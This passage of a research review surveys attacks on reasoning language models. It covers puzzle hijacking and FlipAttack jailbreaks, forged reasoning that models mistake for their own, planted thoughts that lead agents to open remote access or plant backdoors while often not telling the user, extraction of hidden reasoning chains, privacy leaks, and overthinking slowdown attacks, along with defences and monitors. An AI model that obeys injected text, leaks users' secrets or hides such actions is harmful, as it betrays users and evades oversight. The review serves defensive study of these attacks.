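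A puzzle might disguise the harmful request so that no early refusal forms, or it might delay the decision until the refusal signal has weakened. Either would explain how hijacking can succeed despite the flat results, but only the second requires dilution. Applying Ri and colleagues' predictor to hijacking prompts, at the start and end of the puzzle reasoning, would help distinguish the two.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests with thinking on and off, and found that the effect of thinking depended on whether the requests were disguised. Without a disguise, the models refused more than 99% of the requests either way. When an attack called FlipAttack scrambled the text, Qwen3-8B refused 92% with thinking off and 57% with thinking on, while GLM-4.6 refused 95% and 71%. With two other disguises, turning thinking on reduced refusals by less, and in one comparison it didn't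 reduce them.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the effect to diluted attention. A simpler possible explanation is that a model needs to reason before it can unscramble the request, just as o1 needed some reasoning before it could follow the attacker's pattern in the arithmetic tests.

Reasoning can also help a model recognise a disguised harmful request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through long documents, so that the goal became clear only when the model put them together. With 64,000 tokens of input, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. In a smaller version of the model, higher effort mainly reduced failures in which the model assembled the request without recognising it as harmful, from 73% of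 responses at low effort to 13% at high.

A little thinking may be safer than none or a lot. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), text jailbreaks against the image-and-text model R1-Onevision succeeded 69% of the time with its default thinking, 62% with no thinking and 58% with shortened thinking.

The number of reasoning tokens alone is thus a poor guide to safety. Reasoning about what a request means can expose the harm in it, while more reasoning after the model has settled on an answer changes little. Hijacking seems to be risky because the model reasons about something else before it has properly judged the request, although no experiment has yet separated this effect from those of the disguise and the search.

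### Keeping the refusal signal alive

If dilution is the problem, repeating the request should help. Wu, Xiong and colleagues copied the whole input to the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, and refusal rates rose by between 0.4 and 7.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B under FlipAttack, they rose from 57% to 65%, only about a fifth of the drop seen when thinking was on. The test is imperfect because the copy repeated the disguise along with the request, but if diluted attention were the main cause, the recovery should probably have been larger.

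Other defences insert reminders into the model's reasoning. Ri and colleagues tested one that interrupts the reasoning to ask whether the request is harmful. It cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts from 71% to 33%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 45%. The researchers tried nine defences on four models, and none reduced both kinds of error in any model.

A developer with access to the activations can directly strengthen the refusal direction. *Centered Ablation* reports that doing this on Gemma-2-9B limited three jailbreak templates to success rates between 0% and 16%, but a fourth still succeeded more than half the time.

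Detecting a harmful request may be easier than preserving the refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines jailbreaks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The model then complies, but its activations still indicate that the request is harmful. If the same is true of hijacking, a monitor that reads the activations on the request could flag it however long the reasoning grows.

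Such a monitor must also resist being diluted by harmless text. In *LongGuard* (2026), safety classifiers' attention to unsafe text fell by a factor of three to five as harmless filler grew to 32,000 tokens. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives more weight to tokens that look harmful, wherever they appear, and it still triggered after the researchers appended 256 harmless sentences. That padding was in the input, though, and a long chain of the model's own reasoning might have a different effect.

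Liu and colleagues tested defences against hijacking on Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that five existing ones left the attack's success rate between 55% and 98%. Their guard reduced it to 12%, while the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts that went unanswered rose only from 11.4% to 12.0%. The guard uses a separate model to identify what the user is really asking and remove material such as the puzzle. It then blocks the request, passes it on, or limits the target to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. It also checks the target's answers, and without that check the attack succeeded 26% of the time. An attacker who knew the guard's instructions got more requests past the first stage, but the answer check caught them and the final success rate stayed the same.

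## What does an attacker gain from reasoning that can be seen?

When Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to make 12 open models reason for longer, the models answered fewer injected questions and revealed fewer passcodes in their final answers. The researchers also scored the same models on their reasoning chains, as though an attacker could read them, and on that measure the models did worse as they reasoned for longer.

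R1-Qwen-14B, one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, kept the unwanted content out of its reasoning in about 90% of the prompt-injection tests with a budget of 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% with 16,000 tokens. Its robustness in the passcode tests fell by roughly 60%. On directly harmful requests, where longer reasoning had barely changed the answers, robustness fell by 20% to 40% across the models. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law, meaning that longer reasoning makes a model less robust when attackers can see that reasoning.

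### How much of the law is arithmetic

A reasoning chain fails the injection test if the answer to the planted question appears anywhere in it, and fails the passcode test if the passcode does. A word stays in the chain once written, so lengthening the chain can't make any word, even a harmless one, less likely to be found. Failure rates on these two tests could therefore hardly have fallen as chains grew longer, and we can learn little about the models from the direction of the trend.

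The harmful requests are a partial exception because a second model judged whether the text complied. It might count a chain as a refusal if the tested model started to help and then refused, so the fall of 20% to 40% was less inevitable.

The size of the effect has to be measured in all three tests. If every token had carried the same independent risk as R1-Qwen-14B's first hundred, about 35% of its chains would have been clean after 1,000 tokens and almost none after 16,000. If the measured figure is anywhere near 20%, the risk per token must fall considerably as the chain gets longer. That would make sense, since a model tends to go over its input early and may then use thousands of tokens on other things.

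The scoring is also strict enough to fail a model that noted the planted question, wrote that the answer was "paper" and decided to ignore it, even though that model would have done what the developer wanted.

### What the text is worth

Wu and colleagues point out that the practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. A reasoning chain that mentions an injected instruction does little harm if the answer doesn't follow it. The steepest measured decline concerns such mentions, so it is also the least worrying.

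Leaked secrets do harm, and dangerous instructions can too. If a model works through how to build a weapon in its visible reasoning before it refuses, a reader can get the instructions from the reasoning.

Visible reasoning can also help an attacker prepare the next attempt. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that this reasoning reveals part of how the model reaches its decisions.

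### Private data in the chain

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied models acting as personal assistants. Each prompt contained a fictional user's profile, with 26 details such as age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. The model then had to decide whether to share one of the details, such as the user's age, which a doctor's office may need but a restaurant doesn't.

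The researchers used budget forcing to raise the reasoning budget of three open models from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of answers that leaked nothing inappropriate rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning chains containing at least one private detail rose by about 12 points. However, two of the three models also withheld more of the details that they should have shared.

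The prompts told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the private details. Seven of the eight reasoning models tested used a placeholder in about 1% of their reasoning chains or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of chains contained real private data, depending on the model. Green and colleagues examined 100 of the leaking chains by hand and found that most leaks were simple recollection, as when a model that was asked whether to give out the user's age first wrote down the age.

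This text sometimes reached the answer, because the models continued their reasoning there about 5.6% of the time on average. The researchers also tried a simple injection that asked the model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, it revealed at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had missed.

When software replaced the private details in the finished reasoning chain with placeholders before the model answered, answers became about 3 points more private but 8 points less useful on average.

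Newer models have the same problem, though to very different degrees. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models the records of three fictional people and a rule that each person could see only their own. One of the three then asked about another. Qwen3-8B leaked protected data in 55% of its answers with thinking off and 42% with thinking on. Counting leaks in the reasoning as well raised the second figure to 65% of replies. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies contained a leak when the reasoning was included. By the same measure, Google's Gemma 4 31B leaked data in 3% of replies. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

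Thinking doesn't reliably make a model's answers more private. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, leaks in its answers rose from 69% to 79% with thinking on. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that Qwen models with reasoning gave away more private information in conversations with other agents than versions without it. But its results for the smallest models suggest that reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks.

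### Harmful reasoning behind an ordinary answer

An attacker can also deliberately target the reasoning itself. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that puts harmful content into the reasoning while leaving the final answer unchanged. Across five sets of ordinary questions, including medical and legal ones, it succeeded on an average of 83.6% of questions against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and o4-mini. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss the harmful content, but people who rely on the reasoning, such as students, would see it.

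The success rate probably makes the content sound more harmful than it was. Another model rated the harm in the reasoning from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as a success. The researchers made three attempts at each question and kept the most harmful success. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 3.6. OpenAI does not show o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the results for that model presumably come from steps it wrote in its reply or from a summary.

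### Who can read the reasoning now

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole reasoning chain. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also obtained full chains from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models they tested in *EchoCoT*. Wu and colleagues report that in 2025 xAI's Grok showed its reasoning to API customers too.

The other large American providers hide the raw reasoning. OpenAI's API does not return it, though customers can ask for a readable summary and in some settings also receive an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that customers receive either a summary written by a different model or, by default on its recent models, nothing at all. Several of those models may also refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the reply. Google also encrypts its models' reasoning, and Qu and colleagues received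 summaries from three Gemini models for 88% to 100% of their questions.

### What hiding the chain leaves open

If a model can call tools while it reasons, an attacker may be able to cause harm even if nobody reads the reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this with open models that had no real access to tools. They told the models that they could write tool calls in their reasoning, then planted instructions meant to trigger a particular call. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted the instructions in all cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% of cases with a budget of 8,000.

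This is a proof of concept, and some of the decline may again come from the token limit itself, since a model cut off after 100 tokens has little room to write a call. In a real product, a call has no effect until it leaves the model, so other software has a chance to block it even when the reasoning is hidden.

Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. They succeeded at least 10 times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That rate is low, but a single leak can expose a password if the reasoning contains one.

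More recent attacks are automated and far more productive. A model keeps its reasoning in context between tool calls so that it can continue its work, and Qu and colleagues exploited this to extract the reasoning. They counted an extraction as successful if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the tokens matched exactly. They recovered the reasoning chain for 66% of questions on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 42% on GLM-5.2 and 31% on Qwen3.5-Plus. Very long chains were harder to copy in full, and success on the DeepSeek model dropped to 32% for chains of more than 16,000 tokens.

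The researchers had no original reasoning to compare with the text they extracted from commercial models. On five Gemini and Claude models, the extracted text came within 10% of the reported length for 9.5% to 36.5% of questions. A similar length doesn't prove that the text matches, but most claims in the providers' own summaries also appeared in the extractions that were close in length.

The token count that providers report for billing helps an attacker judge how complete a copy of the reasoning is. When Qu and colleagues withheld the count, the attack's average success on the three open models fell from 46% to 15%, then rose to 30% once the attacker adapted by estimating the count from total usage. A system prompt telling the model to protect its reasoning worked better, limiting an adaptive attacker to 10% success. Deleting the reasoning after each tool call stopped the attack, but a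 model needs that reasoning to continue its task.

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would write out the encrypted copies of stronger models' reasoning, even when they came from another customer's session. Developers often publish logs of their agents' work with the encrypted blocks still inside. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 published sessions, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The sessions from real users contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

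Some of this data no longer appeared anywhere in the visible log. One recurring cause was a request to clean up a session before sharing it, because the model's reasoning listed the sensitive values it had to remove. Panfilov and colleagues also showed that dangerous content can be hidden in the reasoning. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 gave car makers sensible advice on preventing theft, while its decoded reasoning went through ways to steal a car.

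The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to the providers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 support page, describes further restrictions. On Anthropic's newest models, the API rejects an encrypted block if anything earlier in the conversation has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the block. On four models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

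Anthropic imposes these restrictions mainly to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. Secrecy may protect less against this than against the theft of a password, because an attacker can train a model on approximate reasoning but can't use an approximate password. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that an attacker can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a model's answers, with or without summaries, and that training other models on this reasoning works better than training them on the answers.

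A refusal can reveal private information from the model's reasoning when the reasoning itself is hidden. Otroshi Shahreza had one fictional person ask whether another had a mental-health diagnosis. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B checked the record in its reasoning before deciding how to respond. It refused to answer for 75% of the people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. For most people without a diagnosis, it answered "no". If half of the people in the records had a psychiatric diagnosis, an attacker who saw only a refusal could guess "yes" and be right three times out of four.

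## Can an attacker plant thoughts that the model takes for its own?

An attacker who has seen how a model reasons can write text in the same style and feed it back to the model. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 and other models displayed to users, altered it and added it to a new request. They tested the attack on 50 requests for criminal plans, each presented as teaching material. o1 normally refused about 98% of them, but the attack reduced that to less than 2% in some tests. The attack was weaker when Zhao and colleagues ran it on later models to compare it with their own puzzle attack.

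Kuo and colleagues say that the altered text hijacks the model's safety reasoning. A more specific explanation from later work is that the model mistakes the text for reasoning it has already done.

### How a model tells who wrote what

A model's own reasoning sits in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's rules, the user's request and any tool results. Software marks each part's role with tags. The model should obey the user within the developer's rules, use tool results only as information, and act on its own reasoning.

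In principle, roles are easy to track. The tags usually contain control tokens, which are reserved for the software and should be impossible to produce with ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model only has to find the most recent control token and read the role name after it, and they show that a two-layer network could do this.

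But training does not force a model to learn that rule. In normal conversations, text tagged as reasoning also reads like reasoning, so a model that identifies reasoning by its style is almost always right. It makes mistakes when an attacker puts text written in the style of one role inside the tags of another.

Models are also poor at recognising whether a chain of thought is their own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning chains they gave to four open models and warned the models that the chains might have been changed. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which chains had been altered, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain or substituted another model's reasoning. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to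 another model's.

### The role-confusion account

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a writer's role mainly from the style of the text, and then give the text that role's authority. They call this role confusion.

To measure it, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles in turn. They recorded the model's activations and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from them. The passages were the same under every tag, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token, it then estimates how strongly the model represents that token as its own chain of thought:

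CoTness = P(role is reasoning | activations at that token).

They applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. The classifier had learned only from tags, yet it responded to style even when the tags contradicted the style. In four open models, user-written text inside tool-result tags still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%.

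### Testing the account with forged reasoning

If models trust whatever sounds like their own reasoning, forged reasoning should work even when its argument is bad. Ye and colleagues had a second model write a short passage in the target model's style, concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They sent the passage and the request in a single message and did not revise the passage after a failure.

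Across six OpenAI models and 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The rate was above 80% on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 family. The same requests without forged reasoning succeeded at most 4% of the time.

The researchers also hid instructions in 100 web pages, telling an agent to upload a file of secrets. These instructions alone worked on 26% of pages for gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% for the other models. With forged reasoning added, they worked on 56% to 70% of pages.

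The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. Forgeries that justified the request with something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the researchers rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one characteristic two-word phrase lowered the success rate to 42%.

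The internal measurements fit this pattern. The forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the models' real reasoning, and rewriting them reduced the average to 29%. When Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by CoTness, the attack's success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. However, half of those attempts used the rewritten versions, so the trend partly repeats the result that rewriting makes the attack fail.

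A test on agents gives more independent evidence. The researchers kept an injected command the same and varied the text introducing it, sometimes just by stating that the user had written the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. This relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the introduction.

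Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the method to measure how much injected text resembled the developer's instructions, and tested it on two newer open models. Their score ranked a successful attack above a harmless prompt about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score based on how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did so 95% of the time on one model and 89% on the other. Perceived role therefore seems to matter, but it isn't the best available predictor of whether an attack will succeed.

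### Style and tags both matter

Ye and colleagues say that style overrides tags, but later work suggests models use both, to different degrees. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet came from a tool result. Fake tags around neutral text fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content without fake tags hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

Attacks that combined the two were effective. In simulated office tasks, the researchers hid a fake user message in a tool result and compared how the model responded when a real user made the same request. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected requests and 28.6% of the real ones, so it refused many requests but hardly distinguished between the two sources. In these tests, the attacker could insert any characters. When software formatted the tool results in standard ways that restrict this, GPT-5.4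 and Opus 5 still carried out injected requests 83% to 87% as often as real ones.

After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake tags, misleading content still fooled it completely. Training against misleading content gave only slight protection, and only against a few kinds of fake tag.

A plain-text label can also influence a model more than a message's real role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions about which tool to use or where to save a file. The models followed a policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator.

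### Planted thoughts in working agents

In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested forged reasoning on newer open models. They gave three models a database of 150 fictional customers and told them not to reveal personal data. They sent each model 100 fixed prompts containing short forged thoughts, ten times with thinking tags and ten times without, for a total of 6,000 runs. The models had refused every request without forged thoughts, but they leaked data in 8.6% to 11.7% of the runs that included them.

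These thoughts were generic. For a second study, the researchers wrote forgeries in a particular model's style and tested them on two other models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, acting as agents in an isolated network. The user asked the agent to summarise a business document, which contained hidden text directing it to do one of two things:

- **Remote access:** open a connection that let an attacker's server run commands and read secrets on the agent's machine.
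- **Backdoor:** add a backdoor to a software project and upload the result.

The hidden text was either an ordinary request presented as a security exercise or reasoning that one of the two models had produced when openly asked to do the task. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which the agent completed the attack.

| Attack and style of the hidden text | MiniMax, with tags | MiniMax, no tags | GLM, with tags | GLM, no tags |
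|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access, MiniMax's reasoning | 42% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Remote access, GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| Remote access, ordinary request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, MiniMax's reasoning | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Backdoor, GLM's reasoning | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, ordinary request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary requests failed in all 400 runs, and the agents usually warned the user about them. When MiniMax received its own reasoning with tags, about 70% of its final replies didn't mention the hidden text. The attacks that worked best were therefore also harder for the user to notice.

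An attacker would need to know which model the agent uses, because MiniMax's style had almost no effect on GLM. GLM never planted the backdoor, even when the attack used GLM's own style. With 50 runs per cell, the 50% result has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Illendula and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison between reasoning and requests. The forged reasoning came from a model working out how to do the task, so it contained a plan, which may account for part of its advantage. A fairer test would give the agent the same plan written both as reasoning and as a request, much as Ye and colleagues rewrote their forgeries in ordinary prose.

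### Why removing the tags isn't enough

Attacks on MiniMax succeeded about five times as often with tags, so removing the tags from documents would have prevented most of the successful attacks. But attacks without tags still succeeded in up to 10% of runs on MiniMax, and in the customer-data study, tags made no clear difference for one of the three models.

Illendula and colleagues also warn that removing tags can move leaks from the answer into the reasoning, where a filter on answers would miss them. Their figures support this for only one of the two models they cite. When tags were removed, leaks found only in the reasoning rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs for Qwen3.8-27B but fell from about 19 to 11 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

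Removing tags is also harder than it sounds. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies fake tags that open a new system message inside a tool result. Depending on the server's settings, the model receives each tag as a single control token or as several ordinary tokens. When it received ordinary tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 40% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85% to 75% on Qwen3-8B.

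Qwen3-8B's reasoning explains most of that difference. When its reasoning was suppressed, the attack using ordinary tokens succeeded only 36% of the time. With reasoning on, the model apparently inferred from the text that a new message was supposed to have begun, and then followed it. The extra reasoning helped the attacker by restoring a signal that the defence had removed.

The standard setting for converting control tokens also misses some tags. Zhan and colleagues found that it left tags for tool calls and results unchanged in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Even where the setting worked, an attacker who searched for alternative spellings could get within 2 to 12 percentage points of the original success rate.

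A defender who can read a model's activations can also raise an alarm when the model represents part of a tool result as coming from someone else, because the software tracks the true role of every passage. Edelman and colleagues built such a detector, and it separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly. But it targets impersonation of users and cannot catch injections that don't imitate another role.

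### When does the agent decide to obey?

A forged thought might determine what the agent does as soon as the agent reads it, or it might influence the reasoning that follows. Jia and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of the outcome is already determined when the agent has just read the thought, using the experiments in which they replayed an agent's task up to an injection and let it continue many times.

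For each situation s, let p(s) be the chance that the agent obeys, and let ȳ be the average chance across all situations. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed when the agent reads the injection is

read-time share = variance of p(s) across situations / [ȳ × (1 − ȳ)].

The denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If the agent always obeys in half of the situations and never in the other half, the share is 1. If it obeys half the time in every situation, the share is 0. If it obeys 80% of the time in half of the situations and 20% of the time in the rest, the variance between situations is 0.09, the total variance is 0.25 and the share is 0.36.

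Turning thinking on lowered this share for Qwen3-8B. But the model's recommended settings for choosing tokens also differ between the two modes, which could change how much its behaviour varies. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on banking tasks with the same settings in both modes. Turning thinking on still lowered the share, from 0.90 to 0.66, while changing the settings alone made almost no difference.

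They then stopped the reasoning at different points and restarted it several times from each. The decision formed gradually. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation in outcomes was fixed when the agent read the injection, 78% after 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70% of it.

An injection can therefore still succeed even if the agent doesn't decide to obey it on first reading. It may only need to steer the next few hundred tokens, and forged reasoning is one way to do that. If an agent mistakes a planted thought for a conclusion it has already reached, the read-time share should rise again. Jia and colleagues didn't test forged reasoning, but their method could be used to check this prediction. The drop they found was clearest for Qwen3 models, so it may not apply to every agent.

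Defenders have some time to intervene while the agent reasons, but they need a monitor that can predict whether the agent will obey the injection. Jia and colleagues showed monitors the first 30% of the reasoning from pairs of runs that started in the same situation, where the agent obeyed the injection in only one run. On banking tasks, even an ideal monitor would have identified the obedient run only about 78% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking off did little better than guessing, even though they were told what the injection said. Stronger monitors, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came within 3 to 17 points of the estimated limit for an ideal monitor across the tests.

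Checking whether the reasoning mentions the injection is not enough to detect a successful attack, because the agent also discussed the injection in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. Sometimes the reasoning gives no warning. In one case, the first half of the agent's reasoning was about finding a bill and never mentioned a password, but the agent then followed the injection and changed the user's password. Every monitor that read this reasoning rated the danger close to zero.

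The researchers had more success when they let the agent continue four times from the same point and had GPT-5 judge its actions. This method came within 1 to 4 points of the limit, even though GPT-5 had to work out which instruction in the tool result came from the attacker. But it requires restarting a model partway through its reasoning, which many commercial services don't allow. If the attack takes several steps, it also requires a safe copy of the environment.

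## Can an attacker make a model think too long or too little?

The attacks described so far target what a model thinks about, but an attacker can also target how long it thinks. If the model reasons for too long, the extra computation costs money and delays the answer, even when the answer is correct. If it reasons too briefly, it may miss an attack it would otherwise have caught.

Overthinking attacks, also called slowdown attacks, use inputs that make a model reason far more than a task needs. They resemble denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a website with requests until it slows down or fails. But one short input can make a reasoning model do a lot of work, so the attacker may need far fewer requests.

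### Decoy problems in retrieved text

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hide a time-consuming puzzle in text that a model reads for a user, such as a web page. This is a prompt injection, but the attacker wants the user to get the right answer, because a wrong one might lead someone to find the puzzle. The hidden text gives the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle without showing the user the solution.

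Models can reason longer about a puzzle than about problems people find harder. Three reasoning models averaged about 21,100 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest about tasks with many small steps they can check, since each check may lead them to go back and correct a mistake. For most tests, the researchers chose Markov decision processes, which are problems about choosing actions under uncertainty and take many routine calculations to solve.

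They tried one generic decoy on nine models. The table gives results for six of them on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that the models answered using Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, with decoy | Increase | Accuracy, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91%, 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13× | 76%, 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 84%, 80% |
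| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 6× | 89%, 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5× | 78%, 83% |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3× | 60%, 60% |

With 100 questions per model, the changes in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The answers almost never mentioned the decoy, so a user would have noticed only a longer wait.

The largest increase was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, which asks simple questions about short passages. The decoy raised o1's token use there from 160 to 7,440, hardly more than it used on FreshQA with the decoy. Across five sets of questions, the decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, so the slowdown factor depends heavily on how easy the original question was.

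Attackers can do better by tailoring the decoy to the page and searching for more time-consuming puzzles. These changes increased GPT-5's reasoning by up to 27.7 times without reducing its accuracy, although more of its answers contained traces of the decoy.

Newer models aren't more resistant. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both normally used about 560 tokens on FreshQA, but the generic decoy pushed o3-mini to 2,180 and GPT-5 to 3,610. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens under attack, 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7.

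Kumar and colleagues also put decoys in the files that coding agents read. The decoys were most effective in a skill file, which contains instructions for a particular kind of task. There, they increased reasoning 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, which was running Kimi K2.6. All the finished programs passed their tests. The reasoning count excludes most of the extra work in Claude Code, where output tokens rose from about 2,500 to 10,500. The agents sometimes wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy puzzle, which an attentive user might notice.

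### Questions that take more work to read

A model can ignore a decoy puzzle if it recognises that the puzzle is irrelevant to the task. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing some letters in the question itself with number codes, which the model has to decode before it can answer. An attacker can submit such a question directly or encode parts of a document that the model will retrieve.

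They compared their attack with the OverThink decoy on programming and mathematics problems. Each cell gives the average response length in tokens, followed by the accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | No attack | OverThink | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, HumanEval | 757, 98% | 787, 99% | 1,928, 98% |
| o3-mini, HumanEval | 822, 93% | 9,096, 96% | 3,039, 95% |
| QwQ-32B, BigCodeBench | 4,181, 67% | 12,511, 15% | 8,532, 63% |

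The o3 model apparently ignored the decoy, while QwQ-32B focused on it so much that most of its programs failed. Encoded letters worked on all three models and barely affected accuracy. OverThink performed much worse in these tests than in Kumar and colleagues' own, possibly because a puzzle looks more out of place in a self-contained programming task than in a retrieved article.

But ExtendAttack's increases were modest, and encoding more than half of the eligible letters didn't lengthen the responses further. The answer would look normal to a user, but anyone who read the input would notice the codes.

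An attacker can also automate the search for time-consuming questions. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into premises and a final question. Their software deletes premises, or swaps premises and questions between problems, and keeps the versions that produce the longest and most hesitant reasoning. The search needs only about 60 queries per model. The resulting problems often make no sense, but models tend to keep looking for an answer instead of pointing this out.

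On problems from the MATH benchmark, the attack raised DeepSeek-R1's average response from 355 tokens to 8,817, a factor of 25. The averages for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose about fourfold. On simpler word problems, o3's average rose 14-fold, but Gemini's rose only from 455 tokens to 594. Wang and colleagues got their headline figure of 26.1 by comparing DeepSeek-R1's single longest responses.

Accuracy matters little here because the altered problems may have no correct answer. The attacker submits the question, so there is no unsuspecting user to fool. The software developed altered problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and those based on the simpler word problems also made the four larger models' responses 2.3 to 8.1 times as long. An attacker could therefore do most of the search on a model that is cheap to run. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) describes a related attack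 that prolongs reasoning by giving the model a role to play.

### Poisoned training and long chains of tool calls

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model reason at length when it sees a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), names two such attacks on reasoning models, BadReasoner and BadThink, but gives no slowdown figures for them.

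An attacker can waste an agent's computation without making any single response unusually long. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that keeps an agent making more calls. According to *Clawdrain* (2026), the agent can still reach the correct final answer, so the user has little reason to suspect anything unless the interface shows the calls.

An attacker may not need to give the tool a false description. In an example from *OverServe* (2026), an agent can check the status of a background process, and the tool's description truthfully explains that the process advances whether or not the agent calls the tool. In two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them were status checks. A filter for false claims or hidden commands would find none in this description.

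Attackers can also use the extra computation for themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe LeechHijack, an attack that makes an agent do work for the attacker while the agent's output still looks normal.

### Who pays for the extra thinking

Suppose an application sends 100,000 requests to a model, each of which normally takes 1,000 reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, and providers charge for reasoning at the output rate. The normal cost is

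100,000 × 1,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $5,000.

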